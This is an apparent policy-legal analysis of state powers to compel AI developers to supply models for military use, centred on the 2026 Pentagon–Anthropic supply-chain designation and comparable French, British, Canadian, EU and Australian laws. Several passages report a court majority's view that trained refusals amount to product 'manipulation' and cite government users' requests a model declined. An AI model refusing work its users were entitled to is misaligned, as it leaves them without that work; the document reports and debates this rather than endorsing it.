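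Most published arguments about nationalizing AI address whether it would be wise rather than lawful. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories cannot protect the most powerful models from Chinese spies, and that elected leaders rather than company executives should command a technology that could decide wars. He expected a government project by 2027 or 2028, but one more like the Pentagon's partnership with its big contractors than a seizure.

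In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reject a national race, arguing that it could provoke a conflict with China, make people more likely to lose control of the technology, and concentrate dangerous power in whoever runs the project. The last objection applies especially to a seizure for military use. A developer's terms of service and its freedom to refuse are weak checks on the executive branch, but nationalization would remove them, and Congress would have to write replacements into law.

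In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Katzke consider a complete takeover unlikely and expect the government to gain control gradually, through security rules, contracts, oversight and investment. The law supports their prediction, because each of those steps has an existing legal basis, whereas a takeover would need a new statute. In a takeover, the government would also have to pay for a very valuable company whose engineers could then resign. The government's purchase of about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025 is an example of the gradual route, although a minority stake does not entitle an owner to the company's trade secrets.

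Aschenbrenner's argument about espionage is the strongest on his side, but it supports government help with security more than government ownership. It is also a weak reason for ownership if a ministry only wants to use a model for weapons work, since the ministry could buy access from a willing developer for much less.

The table sets each power against the four demands, assuming that the developer refuses and that the purpose is military.

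| Power | Priority access | Same model without usage restrictions | Copy of the weights | Model retrained without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 directive | No | No | No; covers foreign targets' communications | No |
| All Writs Act | No | No | No; a warrant might obtain one as evidence | No, and doubtful even in a criminal case |
| Plant-seizure statutes | Possible, if a model counts as an "article" | Possible, by running a seized data center | Possible, if the weights are on the seized machines | Weak; the engineers can resign |
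| Seizure without a statute | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful | Probably unlawful |
| 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | No | Limits copyright remedies to money, but does not cancel the contract | No first copy; further copies if the Pentagon already has one | The Pentagon could alter its own copy, but not make the developer help |
| Emergency economic powers | No | No | Very unlikely without a foreign interest in the weights | No |
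| New law from Congress | Yes | Yes | Yes, with compensation | Yes for the company, but not for engineers who leave |

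## Judging pressure by exclusion: the Pentagon and Anthropic

As far as public records show, the US government has not used any of these powers to take a model from Anthropic. Instead, in February 2026, it threatened to exclude the company from government work unless Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic refused, and the government carried out the threat. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the exclusion, and part of it is still in force.

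### From contract talks to a ban

When the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits, defense and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military customers had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency had vetted the company for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work with these terms in place.

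In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept any lawful use. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two of them.

Starting in December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also objected that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

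Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, after weeks of press coverage. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26.

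At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during that period. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any business with the company. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

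On March 2, the next business day, Michael finished a four-page memo that contained the Pentagon's entire rationale in the California case. Hegseth made the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." The two sides did not reach a deal, and on March 5 the department's chief information officer gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

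### Two designations under two laws

Hegseth made two designations, under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on March 9.

One designation relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which Congress passed in 2010 because it feared attacks on military systems through a global supply chain. The law lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to address the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. He must first determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain to Congress which alternatives he considered.

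The other relied on 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. As National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage an information technology product, maliciously add functions to it, extract data from it or "otherwise manipulate" it. The law's definition of this risk does not mention an adversary. Hegseth also found that an urgent national security interest required immediate action, so he did not wait for Anthropic's response.

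The February 27 announcements went further than either designation. Section 3252 gives the defense secretary no power over other agencies' purchases, or over a contractor's business unrelated to national security systems.

### The California judgment

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the § 3252 designation, but she left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by lawful means. Her final judgment on August 27 reached the same result, mainly on three grounds.

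Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin took much of her evidence of motive from what officials had said. Michael had written that the risk grew as Anthropic began engaging in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Nobody in the government had recorded a supply chain concern about the company before the dispute became public.

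The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused privately. It pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that officials acted only after he rejected their contract term. This is a serious argument, since the timing fits a reaction to the refusal as well as to the publicity. But the refusal does not explain why agencies with no security role had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to cut unrelated ties with Anthropic.

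Lin also ruled that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government acted. Michael had warned in his memo that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic could easily have corrected this claim, because it has no access to its models once they are on military systems. The government later dropped the claim and argued that a future version might contain hidden flaws. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, so there was no emergency. She relied partly on the ruling for the sensor maker Hesai nine days earlier, which also concerned a Pentagon list.

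Lin's third ground was administrative law. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors to do business with Anthropic. She held that § 3252 is aimed at covert acts and does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedure. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment while he was negotiating with the company. The letters to Congress did not discuss any less intrusive measure.

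Anthropic did not win on every claim. Lin rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, on one claim because the evidence did not show that they had made a final decision to drop Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic challenged the § 4713 designation in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which refused on April 8 to suspend it while considering the case. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But they weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference in military supply during an active conflict, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's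 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On September 25 the court upheld the designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to cover what a supplier does to a product, whatever the supplier's motive. Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks and so, in the majority's view, had manipulated its design and operation. MeriTalk reports that Katsas cited government users' requests that Claude had not carried out. He reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might fail when needed.

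This reasoning can be reconciled with Lin's finding that the limits on military use were purely contractual, because the two concern different moments. Anthropic cannot change a model that the Pentagon has already installed, but it could train a restriction into the next one. There is little evidence that it would do so. The refusals described in the California record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was not using the government version of Claude.

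The majority also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude in an overseas military operation. According to the California record, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor. Michael identified no attempt to stop that use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to it. The incident could still have made officials uneasy about relying on Claude, and the majority asked only whether their concern was reasonable.

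Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law against threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not against an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

Her warning applies well beyond Anthropic, because all the leading developers train their models to refuse some requests. OpenAI told the Pentagon that it would not supply models without safety training, so by the majority's definition it has manipulated its product too. The government could reply that a developer that has accepted any lawful use has no contractual limits to enforce through training, and that the secretary must still find a significant risk. But the government would then be judging whether a model is safe mainly by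 its supplier's position on a contract term, which is what Henderson objected to.

### Which exclusions remain

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different measures under different laws. Lin did not rule on § 4713, and the D.C. Circuit did not rule on § 3252 or on the announcements of February 27.

| Measure | Legal basis | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's technology | No statute cited in the order | Judge Lin blocked the agencies that acted on it |
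| Hegseth's ban on contractors' business with Anthropic | None, as the government conceded | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Designation for national security systems | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Judge Lin blocked it |
| Exclusion from Pentagon systems and contract work | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | In force |

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude off its systems, and its contractors may not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Contractors may still use it for other customers, as MeriTalk explained after the April order, and civilian agencies may buy it. After Lin's judgment, Mondaq told contractors that the designation was no longer in effect, but this was true only of the designation under § 3252.

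The two courts do disagree on the Constitution, however. Lin concluded that officials punished Anthropic for speaking, while Katsas concluded that they excluded it for refusing a term they considered essential. A court could hold that the public ban was a punishment and the narrower exclusion an ordinary purchasing decision. But both came from the same negotiations within the same week, so a higher court may well want one explanation of the motive. The courts also differ on procedure. Lin required notice before the exclusion, while the majority accepted prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterward.

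Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. It also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's protections, and that the panel departed from the court's own precedents on due process and ignored direct evidence of retaliation. The government opposed the request on November 18, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, because the ruling could apply to any developer that trains refusals into a model.

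In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample for a forecast. The full court does not appear to have decided by the start of December.

In California, the government appealed the March injunction on April 2 but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The August judgment replaced that injunction, so an appeal against the judgment would matter more. The government normally has sixty days to file one, and the docket of the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California, would show whether it has appealed Lin's ruling.

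### What Anthropic lost and what the Pentagon got

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars and cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Over a hundred business customers contacted it about the ban. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration.

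These figures come from Anthropic's executives, who had an incentive to stress the damage. The government pointed to reports that the company's revenue had grown in the spring. Lin gave those reports little weight because her injunction was already protecting the company by then. The actual loss is therefore unknown, and probably much smaller than Anthropic feared in February.

The Pentagon did not get the permission for any lawful use that it had demanded from Anthropic. It could already use a version of Claude for almost everything except the two disputed purposes, and Anthropic had offered to drop most of the remaining limits. After the exclusion, it had to give up that version too. Anthropic could not switch off the installed copies, so they would have kept working, but the department ordered their removal.

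The department could do this because it had other suppliers. In June Michael said it had completed about two-thirds of its move to competitors, including OpenAI and Google, with minimal disruption (MeriTalk). He had written the memo behind the § 3252 designation, so he had an interest in describing the change as painless.

If the two sides really were close to a deal after the ban, as Michael's email of March 4 suggests, the pressure may have nearly worked, or the Pentagon may have softened its own terms. The email alone does not show which side had made concessions. Lin thought it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a contract after publicly punishing the company.

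Anthropic's bargaining position then improved. On April 7 it announced that its new model, Mythos, would be available for defensive cybersecurity work. It had already briefed senior officials from several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On April 17 Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun deploying it. The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, so if the reports are right, part of the department was adopting a new Anthropic model while the department was removing older ones. Anthropic gave this access voluntarily, and the court record does not describe any change in its two limits.

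### Essential and a risk at once

Hegseth's two threats on February 24 seem to contradict each other. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to national security, while the designation treated it as a danger. Lin saw the contradiction as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage.

The Pentagon's best answer is that an unreliable supplier, one that may withhold or change its model, can do more harm when soldiers rely on that model. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a vendor's power to withhold, alter or attach conditions to critical technology creates a risk even if the vendor never intends sabotage (America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Lawfare considered the designation legally flawed but agreed that Claude raised some real concerns about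 the vendor's reliability.

As an example, Michael recalled that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but to an officer in the middle of an operation it would mean asking a company for permission. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, but this kind of call would have given it a role in the two disputed areas.

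The Pentagon also argued that it would not be enough to stop buying from Anthropic, because contractors might build Claude into products they deliver. That is a practical reason for some kind of formal exclusion. But Michael did not mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that the ordinary rules for barring contractors already restrict subcontracts.

Anthropic answers that it was a predictable supplier. It stated its limits in advance, so the Pentagon could plan around them. It also gave its reasons in writing and offered to leave in an orderly way. It could not interfere with the models already in use, and the Pentagon tested every new one. If the Pentagon could not accept the limits, it could buy from someone else, which Lin's judgment expressly allows.

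The concern about dependence is reasonable and would justify moving to another supplier, but it is harder to reconcile with what the officials did. If they believed that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a model, they had little reason to keep Claude on their networks for another six months, and even less to consider forcing an unwilling company to supply it. The two threats make more sense as bargaining tactics, since each would penalize refusal. By February 27 the administration had apparently dropped the compulsory order in favor of the designation, which it could impose without relying on Anthropic's engineers.

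The government later weakened this explanation in court by saying that the department feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this to mean that Anthropic would have been excluded even if it had accepted the terms. A threat that will be carried out anyway gives a company no reason to comply. But on February 24 Hegseth had offered Anthropic a way to avoid exclusion, so the government's later position looks more like a legal defense than a description of what he intended.

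### Whether the threat moved other developers

A government that fails to persuade one company can still frighten others. Lin thought this was part of the purpose, because officials announced the punishment on social media before starting the formal process. She thought the announcement was probably aimed at other AI companies and defense contractors.

The timing gives this idea some support. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and by May eight companies had agreed to lawful operational use on classified networks. But Hegseth had already ordered the "any lawful use" term for all AI contracts in January. He also told Amodei on February 24 that many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. If that was accurate, the Pentagon did not need to frighten those vendors. OpenAI also added a clause on surveillance on March 2, three days after the ban,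 so at least one supplier could still negotiate.

The evidence that the ban caused fear is better than the evidence that it changed developers' terms. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members had seen contracts end and partnerships freeze, and worried that the government could treat them the same way without findings or process. In a separate brief, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the measures would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Neither group identified a developer that gave up a restriction because of the ban, at least in the passages that Lin quoted. A company that did so quietly would leave little public evidence, so the effect could be larger than it appears.

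The courts have also changed the threat that the next developer faces. Anthropic based its estimate of several billion dollars on losing all its business with federal agencies and defense contractors. Lin's judgment, while it stands, removes most of that threat. The D.C. Circuit's ruling still lets the Pentagon threaten a developer with the loss of defense work, and the threat is more credible now that two judges have upheld it.

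A developer with little defense revenue could accept that loss and keep its limits, but this would be much harder for one that depends on military customers or sells mainly through contractors. During the ban, some contractors had to certify that they did not use Claude and had to rebuild internal tools around other models, according to Mondaq. A contractor that must keep Claude out of its Pentagon projects may decide it is simpler to drop Claude everywhere, even though the law no longer requires it to.

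## Applying the same questions to other democracies

France, Britain and Canada each host a leading AI developer, and each has laws that can force a company to help the state. There appears to be no public record of any of them using such a law to obtain an AI model. France has instead signed a contract with its main developer, Mistral. Britain has used compulsion against Apple, but to get access to users' data rather than to acquire a product.

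### France's requisition power

The French Defense Code once listed what the armed forces could requisition, from lodging in private homes to boats on rivers and canals. In August 2023, the military planning law for 2024 to 2030 replaced the list with a power to requisition any person, company, good or service. *L'indispensable réforme des réquisitions du Code de la défense* (Dupont, 2024) describes who can use this power and when.

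Article L. 2212-1 applies to a present or foreseeable threat that endangers France's essential activities, population, territory or institutions, or that involves its defense commitments to allies. Invoking it requires a decree adopted in the Council of Ministers, which the president chairs. Under Article L. 2212-2, the prime minister can act alone in an emergency if national defense interests justify it. Lawmakers gave the example of recovering a damaged military aircraft from the sea. A weapons laboratory that wants a model for years of research would struggle to show that its need is an emergency.

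French law recognizes intangible property, so model weights could count as a "good". But officials can requisition only as a last resort, normally after seeking an agreement, and the measure must be proportionate and temporary. Taking a permanent copy of the weights fits these limits badly because, as in China, the state cannot meaningfully return a file. Temporary use of a model on the developer's own machines fits much better, though no court has tested either approach.

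The power to requisition people matters more for the fourth demand, a model retrained without safeguards. American engineers can resign rather than carry out an order under the Defense Production Act, but the French government could try to requisition the engineers as well as the company. But retraining can take months, and the longer it took, the harder the requisition would be to defend as temporary and proportionate.

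The state must pay for all direct and certain losses that a requisition causes, unless the company is responsible for them. In its opinion on the 2023 bill, the Conseil d'État, which advises the government on bills and is the highest administrative court, discussed moving disputes over this compensation to the administrative courts. A developer could also ask an administrative judge to suspend the requisition. In urgent cases, the judge can rule within about 48 hours if the measure seriously and obviously violates a fundamental freedom.

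Dupont lists only five decrees since 1959 that authorized this kind of requisition. The recent ones covered airlines and ships' crews during the 1991 Gulf War, airlines again in 2004 to evacuate French citizens from Ivory Coast, and helicopter companies during the 2022 wildfires. None concerned software. In 1991 Air France flew very few requisitioned flights, because the state chartered most of the aircraft it needed under ordinary contracts.

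The government published those decrees. The final text of the 2023 law adopted by the Assemblée nationale also requires a yearly report to parliamentary committees on the compensation paid and fines imposed under the new defense economy rules. An outsider is therefore more likely to learn about a French requisition than about a demand under China's intelligence law, although the French government could classify the details.

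### Priority orders and the 2026 law

France can also order a company that holds a defense or security contract to perform it ahead of all other work. According to the record of an Assemblée nationale committee hearing on the 2023 bill, the state can shorten the delivery time without the company's consent, and the power extends to subcontractors. It resembles a US rated order, except that the company must already have a contract, so the state cannot use it on a developer that has never sold to the military.

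The French Parliament's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) widened the range of contracts covered. It also widened a separate power to make companies hold minimum stocks. That power now covers equipment for digital support and companies without a license to make arms. Ordering companies to hold stocks makes sense for chips and servers, but not for model weights.

The same law also lets the government place a commissioner in any company, including an AI developer, that has a current defense or security contract with the state. The commissioner can demand technical information and attend board meetings. A company that refuses to provide information faces a fine of up to 1 percent of its turnover, capped at €150,000. Commissioners may use what they learn only to check matters such as costs, the company's ability to meet the state's defense needs, and compliance with stock and priority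 orders. They could find out what the company has and whether it could deliver more, but they could not lawfully pass a model to a weapons laboratory.

The 2026 law also created a "state of national security alert", which the Council of Ministers can declare in response to a serious and current threat. Parliament must approve any extension beyond two months. During an alert, lighter purchasing rules apply to some contracts, including certain software contracts. These rules would help the ministry buy a model quickly, but they do not give it any new power to take one.

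### Mistral's agreement with the armed forces

France's Ministry of the Armed Forces has obtained broad access to Mistral's technology without using any of these powers. In March 2025, the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, signed a preliminary agreement with the company, which the ministry described as a step toward closer strategic ties. A three-year framework agreement followed, and the ministry gave formal notice of it on December 16, 2025, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*.

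The agreement covers models, software and services for the armed forces and for public bodies linked to the ministry. *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (Marchandon, 2026) lists the Atomic Energy Commission among these bodies. The commission designs France's nuclear warheads but also does civilian research, and the announcement does not specify which of its staff may use the models or for what.

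Mistral's models will run on French infrastructure. If the French Ministry of Defense operates the machines itself, it has a copy of the weights; if not, Mistral may keep more control. Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, so the ministry could have used those without an agreement, but it could not have obtained the company's unpublished models or its engineers' time that way. Mistral AI's *Through AMIAD, the French Ministry of Defense is advancing research with Mistral* (2026) describes joint research on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle several kinds of data.

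Neither side appears to have published the terms on permitted uses or retraining. The agreement is good evidence that Mistral is cooperating willingly, since the company advertises it and no dispute has surfaced. It also seems likely to count as a defense or security contract, in which case the state can now issue priority orders under it and send in a commissioner.

### British notices and the Apple case

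Britain's best-known compulsion power over technology companies is the technical capability notice, under section 253 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. The home secretary can require a telecommunications operator to build or keep the means to help with surveillance warrants, including the means to remove encryption the operator has applied. The notice must be necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, normally a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. The operator can ask for a review, and the government must contribute to the operator's costs. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

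In January 2025 the Home Office served such a notice on Apple. It demanded the ability to access encrypted iCloud backups anywhere in the world, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption*. The public knows this only from leaks, and the government has refused to confirm or deny it. Apple withdrew the encrypted backup feature from British users, which The Record judged to be effective compliance, but this did not give Britain the worldwide access it had reportedly demanded.

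Apple took its case to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance. The government wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused and named Apple as the claimant in *Apple Inc v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025). In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had replaced the notice with one aimed at British users, and the tribunal soon dismissed Apple's claim because circumstances had changed, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* recounts. The civil liberties group Liberty (2026) announced in August 2026 that Apple had filed a second complaint.

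The case shows that Britain will order a company to change its own product, a power the FBI failed to establish against Apple in the US. But it has limited relevance to a defense ministry because, as with Section 702 in the US, any help the government compels must serve surveillance. Computer Weekly's analysis of the tribunal's decision found that the notice supports targeted interception and not bulk collection. An AI developer that offers a chatbot in Britain probably counts as a telecommunications operator, because the Act defines communications broadly enough to include messages between a person and a machine. The Home Office could then order the developer to make users' conversations accessible, but it could not use the notice to get a model that designs weapons.

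A lesser-known power in the same Act fits an AI model better. Under section 252, a minister can give an operator in Britain a "national security notice", which can require it, among other things, to provide services or facilities that help an intelligence service work more securely or effectively. A hosted model for sorting intelligence reports is plausibly such a service, and the wording might even cover a version with fewer refusals. The notice needs a judicial commissioner's approval and carries the same secrecy. But "intelligence service" means MI5, MI6 and GCHQ (the signals intelligence agency), so the defense ministry could not use this power to demand a model for its own laboratories. Nobody has publicly tested the section on AI, and the secrecy rule would hide most attempts.

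The Act gives military intelligence one route of its own. The chief of defence intelligence can apply for a warrant to interfere with equipment and obtain communications or "any other information" from it. Read literally, this includes a file of model weights. But a minister and a judicial commissioner would both have to find the warrant necessary for national security and proportionate. Breaking into a law-abiding company's computers would be very hard to justify on those grounds in peacetime, when the ministry could try to buy a license instead.

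### Emergency powers, patents and a delayed bill

In a grave enough emergency, the British government could take a developer's property. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the King, on ministers' advice, make emergency regulations if war, terrorism or another event threatens serious damage. A senior minister can make them if there is no time to wait for the King. Ministers must also show that the need is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations can provide for requisition "with or without compensation", so payment to a developer would depend on the regulations themselves or on human rights law. The regulations lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government has used Part 2, even during the coronavirus pandemic.

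The Act does not define property clearly enough to settle whether it includes model weights. English courts have treated some digital assets as property but have been reluctant to treat pure information that way. An order to seize a data center would have a clearer legal basis.

Sections 55 to 59 of the Patents Act 1977 also allow a British government department to use a patented invention for the services of the Crown without the owner's consent. The department must pay the owner, and a court sets the terms if the two sides cannot agree. This could protect a ministry from a lawsuit over a patented training method but, like the similar US law, does not oblige a developer to hand over a file. Britain has no equally general rule for copyright, so its government has less protection than the US government if it copies or alters a model without a license.

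The UK government's 2025 Strategic Defence Review recommended a defense readiness bill with powers to mobilize industry if a crisis turned into conflict, according to the House of Lords Library. Ministers left it out of their program for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026, but the defense ministry told Forces News that it aimed to introduce the legislation during this parliament. The minister responsible said on June 1 that work with industry on the bill was under way, according to the official record, Hansard's *Defence Readiness Legislation* (2026). He also pointed to readiness measures in a separate Armed Forces Bill, but those described in the UK Government's *Armed Forces Bill 2026* include a larger pool of military reserves, not a power over software companies.

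### Google DeepMind and the effect of foreign owners

Among British developers, a ministry would most want models from Google DeepMind, which is based in London but has belonged to the US company Google since 2014. British law covers companies, staff and machines in Britain even under foreign ownership, but Google can keep the model weights in American data centers and decide which London employees have access. A notice under the Investigatory Powers Act can require steps abroad, but British officials would struggle to enforce it against engineers in California.

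A foreign owner's home government can also intervene on its behalf. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand on Apple. The reported replacement notice covered only British users, so American pressure may have narrowed the demand without ending it. The US government would have at least as much reason to object if Britain tried to take the weights of a leading American-owned model.

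The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets British ministers attach conditions to the purchase of an AI company, such as a duty to keep research in the country, but it does not cover Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. Google's agreement with the Pentagon may give the US armed forces better access to DeepMind's work than the British armed forces have. Britain's own arrangements with DeepMind are voluntary. In December 2025, for example, the company agreed to give British scientists priority access to some of its research tools.

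For any developer, the location of the weights, the machines and the people with access is a better guide to what a state could compel than the list of shareholders. Mistral's minority investors include American funds and the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, which became its largest shareholder in 2025. But Mistral's headquarters and many of its engineers are in France, where they could be subject to requisition.

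### Canada's two acts and Cohere

Canada's Defence Production Act is mainly a purchasing law. Mondaq's *Canada considers emergency procurement measures to respond to COVID-19* explains that the minister routinely uses it to buy goods and services for the armed forces. Section 12, which *Organization of Industry for Defence* (2015) reproduces, requires the minister to "organize, mobilize and conserve" the country's resources for defense supply. In context, this is a duty placed on the minister rather than a power to command industry, and the Act does not appear to contain anything like the US power to make an unwilling company accept an order.

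A government lawyer might cite the minister's power to "buy or otherwise acquire" defense supplies under the Government of Canada's *Defence Production Act* (1985). The Act defines these supplies to include "articles, materials, substances and things" needed for defense, and "things" is broad enough that a court might include model weights. But Canadian courts expect clear language before they read a statute as permission to take property, and "otherwise acquire" more naturally covers leases, exchanges and gifts. Both points are untested. The Act's spending rules also mention "requisitioned" supplies, but this seems to refer to the government's internal orders, not seizure from a company.

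Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 allows compulsion. Of the four kinds of emergency it recognizes, the closest to a defense need short of war is an "international emergency", which involves coercion or serious force between Canada and other countries. The cabinet declares the emergency and must then ask Parliament to confirm it. While it lasts, the cabinet can take or control property and services, and direct people to provide essential services they are competent to provide. A developer's engineers are competent to retrain its model, so these powers could cover all four demands. But the Act applies only if no other Canadian law can deal with the situation effectively, and a company could argue that the government should buy a model from someone else.

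Canada's Emergencies Act provides for reasonable compensation for losses. The government has used it once, in February 2022, against protesters who had blocked Ottawa and several border crossings. It compelled tow-truck operators to help clear vehicles and ordered banks to freeze accounts. In 2024 the Federal Court ruled that the government had lacked sufficient grounds to declare an emergency. A developer could therefore expect a serious hearing in court, though that ruling came almost two years after the emergency ended.

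Canada has little need to compel Cohere, its leading developer of language models. The Toronto company sells models that customers can run on their own servers, so the defense department could get a copy of the weights through an ordinary purchase. The US defense contractor Palantir has offered Cohere's models to its own customers. In December 2024 the federal government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere pay for computing power, and in August 2025 it signed a memorandum with the company on using AI in public services. This support gives officials some influence, but there is no sign they have used it to obtain military access. Cohere does not appear to have published defense terms as detailed as the extracts OpenAI released.

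### The EU's priority orders

The European Defence Industry Programme, which took effect on December 30, 2025, gave EU governments a shared framework for defense supply. It is largely a subsidy program, worth €1.5 billion according to Heuking's *New EDIP Regulation 2025/2643* (2026). But the European Parliament and Council's *EDIP Regulation* (2025) also includes priority-rated orders and other measures to secure the supply of defense products. The Council, where member governments sit, must first activate a crisis regime, and it does not appear to have done so.

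Gleiss Lutz's *EDIP takes force* warns that the regulation will affect companies well outside the traditional arms industry. A general-purpose chatbot is still not obviously a defense product. A model that a developer has adapted for a missile or a command system could more plausibly count as one, as could the servers it runs on. Even then, a demand for a new model or for weights that a company does not sell would have a weak legal basis, as it would under US rated orders. The EU treaties leave national security to member states, so France keeps its own stronger powers.

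### Australia's duty to build something new

In the other countries, a developer could argue that an order to retrain a model goes beyond what the law plainly covers. Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 addresses this issue explicitly. Agencies can request voluntary help or issue a notice requiring a provider to use an ability it already has. If the communications minister agrees, the attorney-general can issue a technical capability notice, which requires the provider to build a new ability.

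The law covers anyone who develops software for an online service with users in Australia, so it would reach most AI developers with a product on the market. The help it lists includes the "modification, development or maintenance" of a technology. A notice must be reasonable, proportionate and technically feasible. The attorney-general must normally consult the provider for 28 days, and the provider can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. The provider normally recovers its costs without making a profit. An employee who reveals a notice without authority risks up to five years in prison. Parliament excluded decisions about these notices from the usual statute on judicial review, but a provider can still challenge their legality under the constitution.

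The best-known safeguard is a ban on "systemic weaknesses", which stops the government from making a provider weaken encryption or other protection for everyone. It would do little to help an AI developer resist an order to retrain a model. The refusals trained into a model do not protect users' data as encryption does, and a special version for one agency would leave every other customer's model unchanged.

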